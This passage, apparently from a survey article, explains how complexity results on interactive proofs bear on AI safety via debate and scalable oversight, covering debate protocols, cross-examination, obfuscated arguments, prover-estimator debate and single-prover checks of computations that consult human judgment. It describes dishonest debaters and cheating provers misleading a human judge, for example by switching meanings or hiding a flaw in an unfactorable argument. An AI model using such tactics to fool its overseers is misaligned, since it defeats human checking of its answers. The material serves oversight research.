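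The examples above suggest that each explanation fits a different failure. The verifier trying to check whether all 2ⁿ answers are 0 fails because it can ask only a tiny fraction of the questions. Pointing would not help, since it already has time to write out any question in full. In the PCP example, the verifier fails because it does not read the whole address of x, and it would succeed if it could point to the address in the proof.

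Aaronson and Wigderson regard the disagreement as legitimate, because the answer depends on exactly how a machine may consult its oracle. *An axiomatic approach to algebrization* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova, 2009) combines the two ideas by adding an axiom to the theory that Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani had built on local checkability. The axiom is, roughly, that low-degree polynomials can do the checking. Most known results that use arithmetization follow from the enlarged theory, while many open questions are independent of it.

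### Weaker guarantees do not help

Cryptographers often use arguments, which are proofs that protect the verifier only against provers with limited resources. They study these in the random oracle model, where everyone can query an oracle for a random function that represents a cryptographic hash function. In this model, succinct arguments let a verifier check an ordinary computation of t steps, one that does not query the oracle, in time polynomial in log t.

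*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that succinct arguments in the random oracle model are impossible in general for computations that query the oracle. For some deterministic computations of t steps, the number of queries the verifier makes to the oracle cannot grow more slowly than t. For some nondeterministic ones, the length of the argument cannot grow more slowly than t. Both limits apply even if the prover and verifier can interact, and even if the argument only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

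Limiting the prover does not help, as a simple example shows. Suppose that a computation asks the black box a million fixed questions and reports whether the number of 1s among the answers is odd. A cheating prover picks one question at random, pretends that its answer is the opposite of the true one, and otherwise follows the honest prover's program. This changes the reported result, so the prover argues convincingly for the wrong conclusion. A verifier that asks 1,000 of the questions will notice with probability at most 1/1,000, and the cheating prover does hardly any more work than an honest one.

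Cryptographers wanted such arguments in order to verify long computations in stages, with each new argument certifying that the verifier accepted the previous one. The verifier queries the oracle, so each new argument has to cover those queries. Practical systems replace the oracle with a real hash function, whose program anyone can read and convert into a circuit. They rely on the assumption that the hash function is as secure as a random oracle.

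Another way to avoid this failure is to change the oracle. Barbara and colleagues contrast their result with that of *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, in which Chen, Chiesa and Spooner construct such arguments for a random oracle that comes with a random low-degree extension.

An earlier model has the oracle attach a digital signature to every answer. In the example, the prover could then collect a million signed answers. Checking the signatures and counting the 1s requires no oracle queries, so an ordinary succinct argument can prove that the count is correct. To change an answer, the prover would have to forge a signature.

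## What AI safety via debate takes from these theorems

When developers train an AI system, a person's opinion is often the only check on its answers. People can say whether a plan seems acceptable, but nobody can write down how they decide as a program. In complexity theory, such a judge is an oracle without signatures or a low-degree extension. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them compete before such a judge. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that said the most true and useful things.

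Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. All possible arguments about all destinations form an enormous tree, but the judge follows a single branch. If both debaters choose their statements well, that branch should have the same winner as the whole tree. The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

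### A quantified formula as a game

To estimate how much a debate could verify, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumed that both debaters play optimally. **Under these assumptions, debate solves exactly the problems in PSPACE.**

The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a quantified formula, "there exists x₁ such that for all x₂ there exists x₃ …", followed by a condition that a fast algorithm can check. Alice argues that the formula is true and chooses the values of the "there exists" variables, while Bob argues that it is false and chooses the values of the "for all" variables. They choose in the order the variables appear, and Alice wins if the condition holds at the end. Alice can therefore force a win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out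 which player can force a win by exploring the game one branch at a time.

The false formula "there exists a y that differs from every x" needed three rounds of polynomials in Shen's protocol. In a debate about it, Alice chooses y, Bob chooses the same value for x, and the judge sees that they are equal.

The judge uses no randomness and checks the condition only on zeros and ones, so the proof needs no polynomials. The condition may also contain oracle queries, which the judge can make directly, so DEBATE = PSPACE holds relative to every oracle. For example, no single prover could show the judge that an oracle's 2¹⁰⁰ answers are all 0. With two debaters, the judge can check this claim with one query, because if it is false, Bob can name a question whose answer is 1.

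Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, although there are six. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half with the wrong count.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
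| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that 15 = 3·5. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate takes 100 rounds.

The sum-check protocol also splits a sum into halves, but then merges the two claims into one at a random field element. The protocol by Chang and colleagues that works relative to every oracle tosses a coin to choose a half, so it may catch a lie with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In debate, Bob chooses the half instead, and he always catches the lie if he knows which half is false.

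The number of statements also determines which problems a debate can solve. With no statements, the judge can solve the problems in P. With one statement by Alice, the judge can solve those in NP. Each further statement adds a quantifier, so a debate with a fixed number of statements reaches a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. Reaching PSPACE requires the number of statements to grow with the length of the question.

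### Which results survive a human judge

The protocol for IP = PSPACE reaches the same class with one prover, but its verifier has to evaluate a polynomial that encodes the problem, or compute a position in some other suitable encoding of it. MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem also depend on such encodings. All three theorems fail relative to some oracles, and IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP fail relative to almost all oracles.

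In June 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, both then at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a rule of thumb based on this difference, that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. They reasoned that the verifier in AI safety is usually a person. A person can answer questions, but nobody has a circuit that computes that person's judgment or can evaluate the judgment at field elements such as 5 and 3.

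"AI safety via debate" does not define "non-relativizing result" exactly, and it says that an application that breaks its rule against such results would be welcome, because non-relativizing methods are often stronger. The rule applies only when the verifier resembles a person. If a program can check the answers, as it can for a formal proof, the algebraic methods can still be used.

Relativizing is also not enough to make a result useful. Giving everyone the same oracle models the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machines' intuition, so *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses a second oracle to model the machines' limits.

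Irving and Marshall compare what it takes to reach three classes with and without the algebra:

| Class | With methods that do not relativize | With methods that relativize |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate but may be on the same side | Two competing provers, with everyone able to question separate copies of both |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point into a table of unlimited size |

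RE contains the problems whose yes answers a program can eventually confirm, given unlimited time and memory, such as whether a given program halts. The 2020 theorem that provers with entangled particles can reach RE uses finite fields again. Competing provers can instead commit to a table, refer to its cells by pointers, and move a pointer one cell at a time in a way others can check. Irving and Marshall call this row "silly", since no computer has unlimited memory.

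The method in the NEXP row is called cross-examination. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced it in *Writeup* after holding debates between people about physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The claim about displacement is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the spill follows only if it includes the air. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the dishonest debater could switch to the meaning that made that step correct.

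Under cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater from before the attack. The copy has no information about which meaning will be convenient later. Brown-Cohen and his coauthors note in a later paper that one can make such a copy of a language model by removing the earlier messages from its context.

Asking separate copies of a debater one question each has the same effect as adding a second prover to an interactive proof, because the copies behave like a fixed table of answers. Suppose Alice claims that some assignment satisfies a formula with exponentially many clauses. Bob names a clause that Alice's table violates, and the judge asks three copies of Alice for the values of the clause's three variables. The verifier in the MIP = NEXP proof has no opponent to name a violated clause, so it needs sum-check and a low-degree table.

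### The fairness of a contract

Consider whether a long contract is fair. To use the algebraic methods, a verifier would need a polynomial that expresses fairness.

A contract of 20,000 characters takes 160,000 bits, and there is a multilinear polynomial in 160,000 variables that agrees with a judge's verdict on every text of that length. Its degree is small compared with a large enough prime. But its value at a random field point is a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts on all 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts, which is too many to collect. The judge also cannot find the value by reading a single text, because the point's coordinates can be numbers such as 5, while the bits of a text are only 0 or 1.

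One could instead treat each character as a field element by numbering A to Z from 1 to 26, adding three punctuation marks, and calculating modulo 29. Every sequence of field elements is then a text, and one can draw a line through any two texts of equal length. The line through "rent" at x = 0 and "sale" at x = 1 reaches "tzjs" at x = 2.

A person can at least be shown such a text, but unless the verdicts along the line are all the same, they will not fit a low-degree polynomial. The line contains 29 texts, so a yes-or-no judge gives the same verdict on at least 15 of them. A polynomial that matches the verdicts therefore takes one value at 15 or more points without being constant, so its degree is at least 15. Modulo any prime p, the degree is at least p/2, so Lipton's procedure would need the verdict on at least half the texts on the line.

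The random instances do not help either. A random instance of the permanent is just another matrix, but almost all texts of 20,000 random characters are gibberish, and opinions about gibberish give no information about whether a particular lease is fair.

Sum-check requires the verifier to evaluate a low-degree polynomial for the judgment at a random point, but the verifier lacks a way to do this. The multilinear polynomial for the judgment meets all of sum-check's other requirements.

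Alice can still replace the claim that a contract is fair with claims about individual clauses, each with the definitions it relies on. This resembles Expand in the proof for the permanent, but the debate has no equivalent of Shrink, because contracts have no suitable counterpart to the line through two matrices. Instead, Bob picks one claim and the judge ignores the rest.

### One human judgment for a long computation

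*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses contracts as its motivating example. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage of a contract matters. But experts cannot read every contract that a language model drafts during training.

Their theorem concerns a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, some of which ask for human judgment on a text of length l. With cross-examination, the debate goes as follows:

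1. Alice carries out the instructions and records every step.
2. Bob names a step that Alice got wrong.
3. The judge looks up only that step and the entries it depends on. If the step called for human judgment, a person makes that judgment.

The honest debater needs time proportional to T·log T, and the judge needs time proportional to l·log T. The number of human judgments is constant. If checking a contract takes 10,000 judgments, a person still has to make only one. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

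Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination. As in the prime-counting debate, Bob repeatedly chooses half of the computation. If the computation uses S bits of memory, the judge needs time proportional to S·log T. The single-prover protocol by Reingold and his coauthors takes time roughly S² and relies on the PCP theorem, so it does not apply when the computation consults an oracle.

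In another version, Alice also proposes the solution, such as the contract, and an argument for it that a person could check step by step. The honest debater's time limit then covers only defending the solution, because finding one may be much harder.

People also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow each judgment to be random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice might say that three-quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the fraction who find the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

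Small errors can add up in this version, so the theorem assumes that changing the probability of every judgment by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kε. The number of human judgments grows as K², so the method saves work only if K is well below √T. The constants are also large. For K = 1, the published protocol draws about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have checked this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

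All these versions treat human judgment as the standard of correctness. If people consistently misread a certain kind of clause, an honest debater who predicts their judgments will defend the misreading.

Algebra can still help when provers compete, by shortening the game. Competition alone is enough to reach PSPACE, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 1997 paper in which Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian used non-relativizing algebraic methods to obtain two-prover games for PSPACE with fewer rounds than standard interactive proofs need. As before, these methods need a written description of the problem, so they cannot shorten a debate that depends on human judgment.

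### How little of the debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge reads from both the question and the debate. It proves that reading a number of bits proportional to log n suffices for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added advice string of polynomial length that can depend only on the input's length.

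The proof uses cross-examination and circuits rather than polynomials over finite fields. Because DEBATE = PSPACE, an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge can solve the problem. That judge can be written as a circuit with m gates. After the ordinary debate, Alice states the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The new judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ m bits, and the stated values of the gate and its two inputs, which take three more. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. If Alice's values are consistent but the circuit's output favors Bob, Bob points to the output.

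In the other direction, a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can read at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If ℓ is proportional to log n, this number is polynomial. The debate can then omit every position the judge would never read, and a list of the judge's choices fits into the advice string.

The same counting shows that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n input bits, because the judge must be able to reach each of them. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most a few bits.

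Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the minimum number of queries at around 20 for a million-bit input, whatever the problem. Their upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit, and is 43 queries for a circuit with n² gates.

The verifier of a probabilistically checkable proof reads only a constant number of its bits, but such proofs work for NP and require a special encoding. In a debate, Bob gives the address of the error, which makes up most of what the judge reads. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is a known circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of adding human judgments as an open problem.

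### Flaws that neither debater can find

Sum-check protects the verifier even when nobody is looking for the prover's mistake. In a debate, the judge relies on Bob to be willing and able to expose a false claim by Alice. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that debate's assumption of two equally able models, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic.

The theorem about PSPACE also assumes optimal play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sorts debate and several other training methods by the problems they could solve with optimal models. A commenter replied that physical machines probably cannot solve problems outside P. If so, no real debater could play the optimal strategy, and proofs about optimal play would not show that real debaters are safe. Others in the discussion thought it was still useful to know what happens in the ideal case. Irving and colleagues had described their complexity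 results as only analogies.

Barnes and colleagues reported that, in the experiments that followed, a dishonest debater could present an argument too big for either side to understand. The honest debater might know that the argument was wrong somewhere but be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two secret primes of 150 digits each. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known fast method on an ordinary computer finds its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, and to defend this she divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

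Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but cannot tell which. If he could always name the right range, he would find the factor after about 150 rounds of dividing it further. He has about a 1/10 chance of guessing right in each round, so guessing throughout succeeds with probability around 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either.

Using a random field element has an advantage over relying on an opponent to find the error. If the prover in sum-check gives a false count of the factors, the false claim almost certainly carries over to the next round, even though the verifier doesn't know which part of the sum is wrong. But the honest prover must compute sums over exponentially many terms.

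Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step of the argument, so Bob can check the steps one by one until he finds the mistake. But Alice can no longer leave most of the argument unstated and expand only the part that Bob questions. A debater defending a large software change, for example, would have to explain in advance why every piece of the code works.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

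Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, lets Alice leave parts unstated again but gives Bob an easier job. Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice divides the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They then divide that subclaim in the same way.
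4. After d levels, human judgment settles a small final claim.

In every round, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, the score depends on how Bob's probability compares with human judgment.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. He can then reject the claim that x is prime while giving a probability of 90% to each of Alice's subclaims that a particular range contains no factor. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one. Bob's estimate for that range is off by only ten percentage points, and after another division the error is only one point.

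Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. Their construction starts from Alice's strategy and repeatedly adjusts Bob's probabilities to remove any error she could exploit. The computation Bob needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, because he must describe every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

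The difficulty now falls on an honest Alice. Suppose she makes a correct argument with 100 necessary steps. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which, so he gives each step a 99% probability of being correct. Alice can show only that one of these estimates is off by a percentage point, and the judge would see much the same thing if the argument were obfuscated.

The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100. A majority vote in which two-thirds of the evidence agrees has ρ = 4, because reversing it requires errors in a quarter of the supporting evidence.

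If Alice can answer all the subclaims in a ρ-stable argument, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against a suitable Bob, her average score is at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Alice must therefore answer almost all questions correctly to earn the score that honesty guarantees. If no stable argument exists, she may lose even when her answer is correct, but using an unstable argument does not help her win with a false answer.

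The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used the conditional probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. Three of the coauthors found the mistake and repaired the proof by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from UK AISI, where Irving and Marshall worked, cautions that most real arguments contain at least one unstable step. For instance, a debater may begin by restating the question, and a mistake there can ruin the rest of the argument. UK AISI considers every debate protocol so far insufficient in some way and lists systematic human error among the open problems.

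### Arguments that can survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice states the subclaims and says which are true. Bob may object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, and Alice loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, and they continue with that one.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support an assumption, and lists 66 that do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are wrong. A random check of one entry finds an error with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, one wrong entry could reverse the majority, and a random check would find that entry with probability only 2%. Bob can reject an argument like this as too sensitive to a single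 error.

For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight of all the subclaims is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. In the first example, a weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 papers gives a total of about 3.9. If errors have reversed the conclusion and Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to these weights, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

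Randomness works here for much the same reason as in sum-check. A wrong low-degree polynomial is wrong at almost every point, and a false conclusion in a stable argument requires errors in a substantial share of the evidence. That share is much smaller than in sum-check, so Bob is more likely to miss the false claim. Over d levels, he catches it with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, one repetition has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. About 14,000 repetitions, each ending with a human judgment, reduce the chance of missing it to below one in a million. If every claim rests on 99 others, the full argument has about 9.5 billion final claims. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion claims. In prover-estimator debate, 99 subclaims would multiply Bob's computation by 2²⁹⁷.

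The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, whatever Bob does. Bob can follow the same procedure against every Alice, without knowing which subclaims are false. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee against false answers holds only on average over many questions.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments, and may use that choice to influence the judge on other matters, even when the verdict is correct.

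Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better for a given argument if human judgment is a black box. Suppose every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ and all its final claims are different. Then, for any checker that asks for m human judgments, some set of changed judgments reverses the conclusion but alters the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the argument. The proof generalizes the reasoning about one hidden answer by changing a set of answers that the checker rarely asks about. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the probability changes by less than 10 percentage points for a checker that asks for 100 judgments, even if the checker sees the whole argument and Bob helps honestly.

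To do better, a protocol would have to use more than the judge's answers. IP = PSPACE shows how much a verifier can gain from a written description of the problem. Li and colleagues find it implausible that these methods will extend to human judgment, since one would essentially have to "read the code" behind it. They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way could help.

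## Single-prover proofs when human judgment is robust or has algebraic form

Debate needs a second AI system that is able and willing to expose the first one's mistakes. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi ask when a verifier can do without the second system for computations that consult human judgment, modeled as an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that a single prover is not enough for some of these computations, because the result can depend on every answer the oracle gives. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore add an assumption about either the computation or the oracle.

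### Committing to the answers and checking a sample

A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Changing one answer can lead to different questions later. For example, if a judge wrongly classifies a contract as a lease, the next questions may be about rent, and correct answers to those questions do not count as errors.

Suppose a computation asks for 10,000 human judgments, and the prover claims that the result is "yes". They proceed as follows:

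1. The prover carries out the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the record. It computes the fingerprint with a hash tree, so it can later reveal any single entry and prove that the entry belongs to the record.
2. The prover shows that it knows a record with this fingerprint that fits the computation. With the recorded answers, the computation must ask exactly the recorded questions and end in "yes".
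3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and people answer the same questions.
4. The verifier accepts if step 2 succeeded and all the answers match.

Step 2 requires no human judgment, because it treats the recorded answers as ordinary data. The prover can therefore use Kilian's protocol, which is based on probabilistically checkable proofs. The prover must show that it *knows* a suitable record. The existence of one would mean little, because fingerprints are much shorter than records and so many records share each fingerprint. But if the hash function is secure, no prover can find two records with the same fingerprint in a reasonable time.

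If the true result is "no", robustness implies that every record ending in "yes" has more than a fraction ε of wrong answers. The prover commits to its record before the verifier picks entries to check. With ε = 0.01, the verifier needs 200 human judgments, and a record with more than 1% wrong answers escapes detection with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. For other values of ε, using 2/ε judgments keeps this probability below 1/e², or about 0.14. With 1,375 judgments, the probability for ε = 0.01 falls below one in a million, apart from the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography.

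The number of checks depends on ε and not on the length of the computation, so 200 judgments would also be enough for a computation that uses ten million. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one judgment, but Bob tells the judge where to look. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob can object that a conclusion is too sensitive to errors, whereas Chen, Kalai and Xi assume that it is not.

### Provers with unlimited computing power

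A prover with unlimited computing power could find two records with the same fingerprint and decide which one to use after seeing the verifier's choices. Against such a prover, Chen, Kalai and Xi replace the fingerprint with an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long string and rejects with high probability if the string is far from every acceptable one.

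Here the string is the true record of questions and answers, which the computation and the oracle determine but the verifier does not have. If the true result is "no", robustness guarantees that the true record is far from every record ending in "yes". The verifier asks the prover for the few entries it needs and checks the answers with the oracle. It must also check that the computation asks those questions. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier can use the layer-by-layer protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

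If later questions do depend on earlier answers, computing those questions requires the oracle, so the layer-by-layer protocol cannot check them. The verifier instead starts with the final result and works backward, using a separate proof of proximity for each level of questions. Each proof guarantees only that the questions fit some record close to the right one, and the prover could have several such records to choose from. The prover must therefore first send a checksum for each level, and no two records close to the right one have the same checksum.

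The table compares the resources needed for a computation with ℓ oracle questions in d levels, an input of length n and a circuit of depth D. The entries leave out constants, logarithmic factors, the length of the questions and the security parameters.

| Questions | Cheating prover | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of earlier answers | Unlimited | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
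| In d levels | Unlimited | d/ε | d·(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d·D |
| In any number of levels | Polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |

Protection against unlimited provers requires a lot of resources. With a million questions and ε = 0.01, the term εℓ is 10,000, and the verifier's time grows with εℓ times the circuit's depth. If the computation chains fifty judgments, each depending on the one before, all the resource requirements rise by another factor of about fifty.

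These protocols still use algebra. The checksums come from Reed–Solomon codes, whose codewords are lists of values of low-degree polynomials. But the algebra applies only to the record and the written part of the computation, so nobody has to evaluate human judgment at a field element.

### A majority vote and a void contract

Suppose people classify 10,000 product reviews as favorable or unfavorable, and the computation reports whether most are favorable. If only 4,000 are, a prover who claims a majority has to falsify at least 1,001 answers. Checking 20 answers at random catches at least one false answer with probability 88%.

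If 4,990 reviews are favorable, 11 false answers are enough to create a false majority, and twenty checks will almost certainly miss them. The definition requires robustness for every input, so a majority vote does not satisfy it if the result can be close. The verifier can instead accept only records with at least 6,000 favorable reviews. A false claim of a majority then requires at least 1,000 wrong answers, but the verifier will also reject true claims when the majority is narrow.

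Now suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses, and one illegal clause makes the contract void. The prover only has to lie about that clause, and 200 random checks have a 2% chance of finding the lie. The computation is robust only for ε below 1/10,000, so the protocol would need more than 20,000 judgments, while judging every clause takes 10,000.

This is a serious limitation, because *How to Avoid Debate* opens with the example of a contract in which every passage must be correct. Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural assumption, arguing that people make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few answers is not very meaningful. But the verdict on the void contract is meaningful, and lawyers read every clause because a single one can void a contract.

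Chen, Kalai and Xi also suggest making computations robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority opinion of several people. This helps against occasional human error, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies on one clause. With 101 opinions on each clause, the record has 1,010,000 answers, and 51 lies about the illegal clause, or about one answer in 20,000, are enough to reverse the verdict. Asking more people does not raise this share.

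Asking different questions could increase the share of the record that the prover must falsify. People could judge whether a random half of the contract contains an illegal clause. If the contract has one illegal clause, the right answer is "yes" about half the time, so the prover would have to falsify about half the record to hide it. But each judgment would then require someone to read 5,000 clauses.

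### When the judges disagree

The protocols treat human judgment as a fixed function that the prover can also query. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas a human reviewer can make mistakes. Even an honest prover passes 200 checks with probability only 13% if the human checkers disagree with 1% of its record.

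Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, allow for such disagreement when the claim is about an average, such as the share of an AI model's replies that are harmless. An auditor working alone needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations to distinguish two possible shares that differ by g. If the model's owner acts as the prover, the owner makes about 1/g² evaluations and the auditor only about 1/g. For a difference of one percentage point, the auditor needs around 100 evaluations instead of around 10,000, up to constant factors.

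To allow for disagreement between evaluators, the protocol repeatedly splits the owner's claimed total into parts and picks one at random, until a single reply remains. The auditor scores that reply and rejects with probability equal to the difference between its score and the owner's. An honest owner therefore risks rejection only to the extent that the evaluators disagree.

If their scores differ by κ on average, the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. With g = 10 percentage points, the guarantee disappears when the average disagreement reaches five points. At four points, the auditor needs about 25 times as many evaluations as with no disagreement. Unlike many measures of a model's performance, the verdict on the void contract is not an average of this kind.

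### One oracle query at a random field point

Chen, Kalai and Xi have another protocol that does not require robustness. It assumes that the oracle O is a low-degree polynomial and that the verifier can query it at any point of the field. If the computation asks S questions, the protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover constructs a polynomial G such that G(i) is the i-th question for i = 1, …, S. It also constructs F(z) = O(G(z)), so that F(i) is the answer to that question.
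2. The prover commits to G and F by a cryptographic method that limits their degrees. It can later prove the value of either polynomial at any point, but it can no longer change them.
3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation asks the questions G(1), …, G(S) and ends in "yes" when the answers are F(1), …, F(S).
4. The verifier picks a random field element u, and the prover reveals G(u) and F(u). The verifier asks the oracle for its value at G(u) and accepts if F(u) = O(G(u)).

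The published theorem represents each question as a single field element. For yes-or-no answers, it is better to give each bit of the question its own coordinate, which makes G a list of polynomials. With a single field element, a low-degree polynomial could fit the answers only if they were all the same, as with the verdicts on texts modulo 29.

The earlier oracle answers 1 only to the question (1, 0), and its multilinear extension modulo 13 is x(1 − y). Suppose a computation asks the questions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outputs "yes" if both answers are 0. The true answers are 1 and 0, so the correct output is "no".

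The line through the two questions is G(z) = (2 − z, z − 1), and the true answer polynomial is (2 − z)². A cheating prover commits to this G but claims that the answer polynomial is F(z) = 0. If the verifier picks u = 5, then G(5) = (−3, 4), where the oracle's value is (−3)² = 9 modulo 13. The prover's value is 0, so the verifier rejects. This prover escapes detection only if u = 2.

In general, G has degree at most S. If O has degree d, then F(z) and O(G(z)) both have degree at most S·d. If they differ, they agree on at most S·d points, so a random u fails to distinguish them with probability at most S·d/p. For a million questions, an oracle of degree 1,000 and a prime p near 2¹²⁸, this probability is below 10⁻²⁹. The prover might also break the cryptography, but that is very unlikely if the cryptographic assumptions are right.

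A single false answer makes F wrong at almost every point, so one query is enough. The verifier can check whether the number of 1s among a million answers is odd, even though changing any one answer would change the result.

### Who can answer questions at field points?

In the example, the verifier asked the oracle about (10, 4), which is not a real question because its coordinates are not bits. A stored database can supply values at such points. If it holds 2³⁰ bits, its multilinear extension has 30 variables, and the extension's value at any field point is a weighted sum of all the bits.

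A computer can find this sum in one pass through the database of about a billion entries. The verifier makes only one such query, but it must trust whoever computes the sum. The honest prover needs many more values to construct F, and may need up to 30 million of them for a million questions to this database.

Human judgment does not come in this form, as the example of the fair contract showed, but one could try to learn a polynomial that approximates it. Chen, Kalai and Xi describe their protocol as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. Suppose that a judge's verdict on a lease is a degree-2 polynomial in twenty yes-or-no features. This polynomial has at most 211 coefficients, so a few hundred well-chosen verdicts could determine it.

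The verifier could then evaluate the polynomial at any field point. But a written formula would replace the black box, and the proof would be about the formula's verdicts. If the formula gave the wrong verdict on a certain kind of lease, the prover could prove that verdict while following the protocol.

### Tasks without a description

Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open which realistic tasks are robust and whether their protocols would be efficient in practice. They also ask for a general theory of how to make tasks robust through redundancy, and for other assumptions under which a single prover is enough. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) continues this work with new interactive proofs for computations that consult an oracle.

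Another open question, raised by Chen, Kalai and Xi, is whether interactive proofs could work when the verifier has no description of the computation. In all the protocols above, the verifier has a description and lacks only the time to carry it out. It could in principle judge every clause of a contract and combine the verdicts. But for a task that people do not know how to do, such as designing a drug for an untreatable disease, there may be no such description.

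### Models that prove their answers

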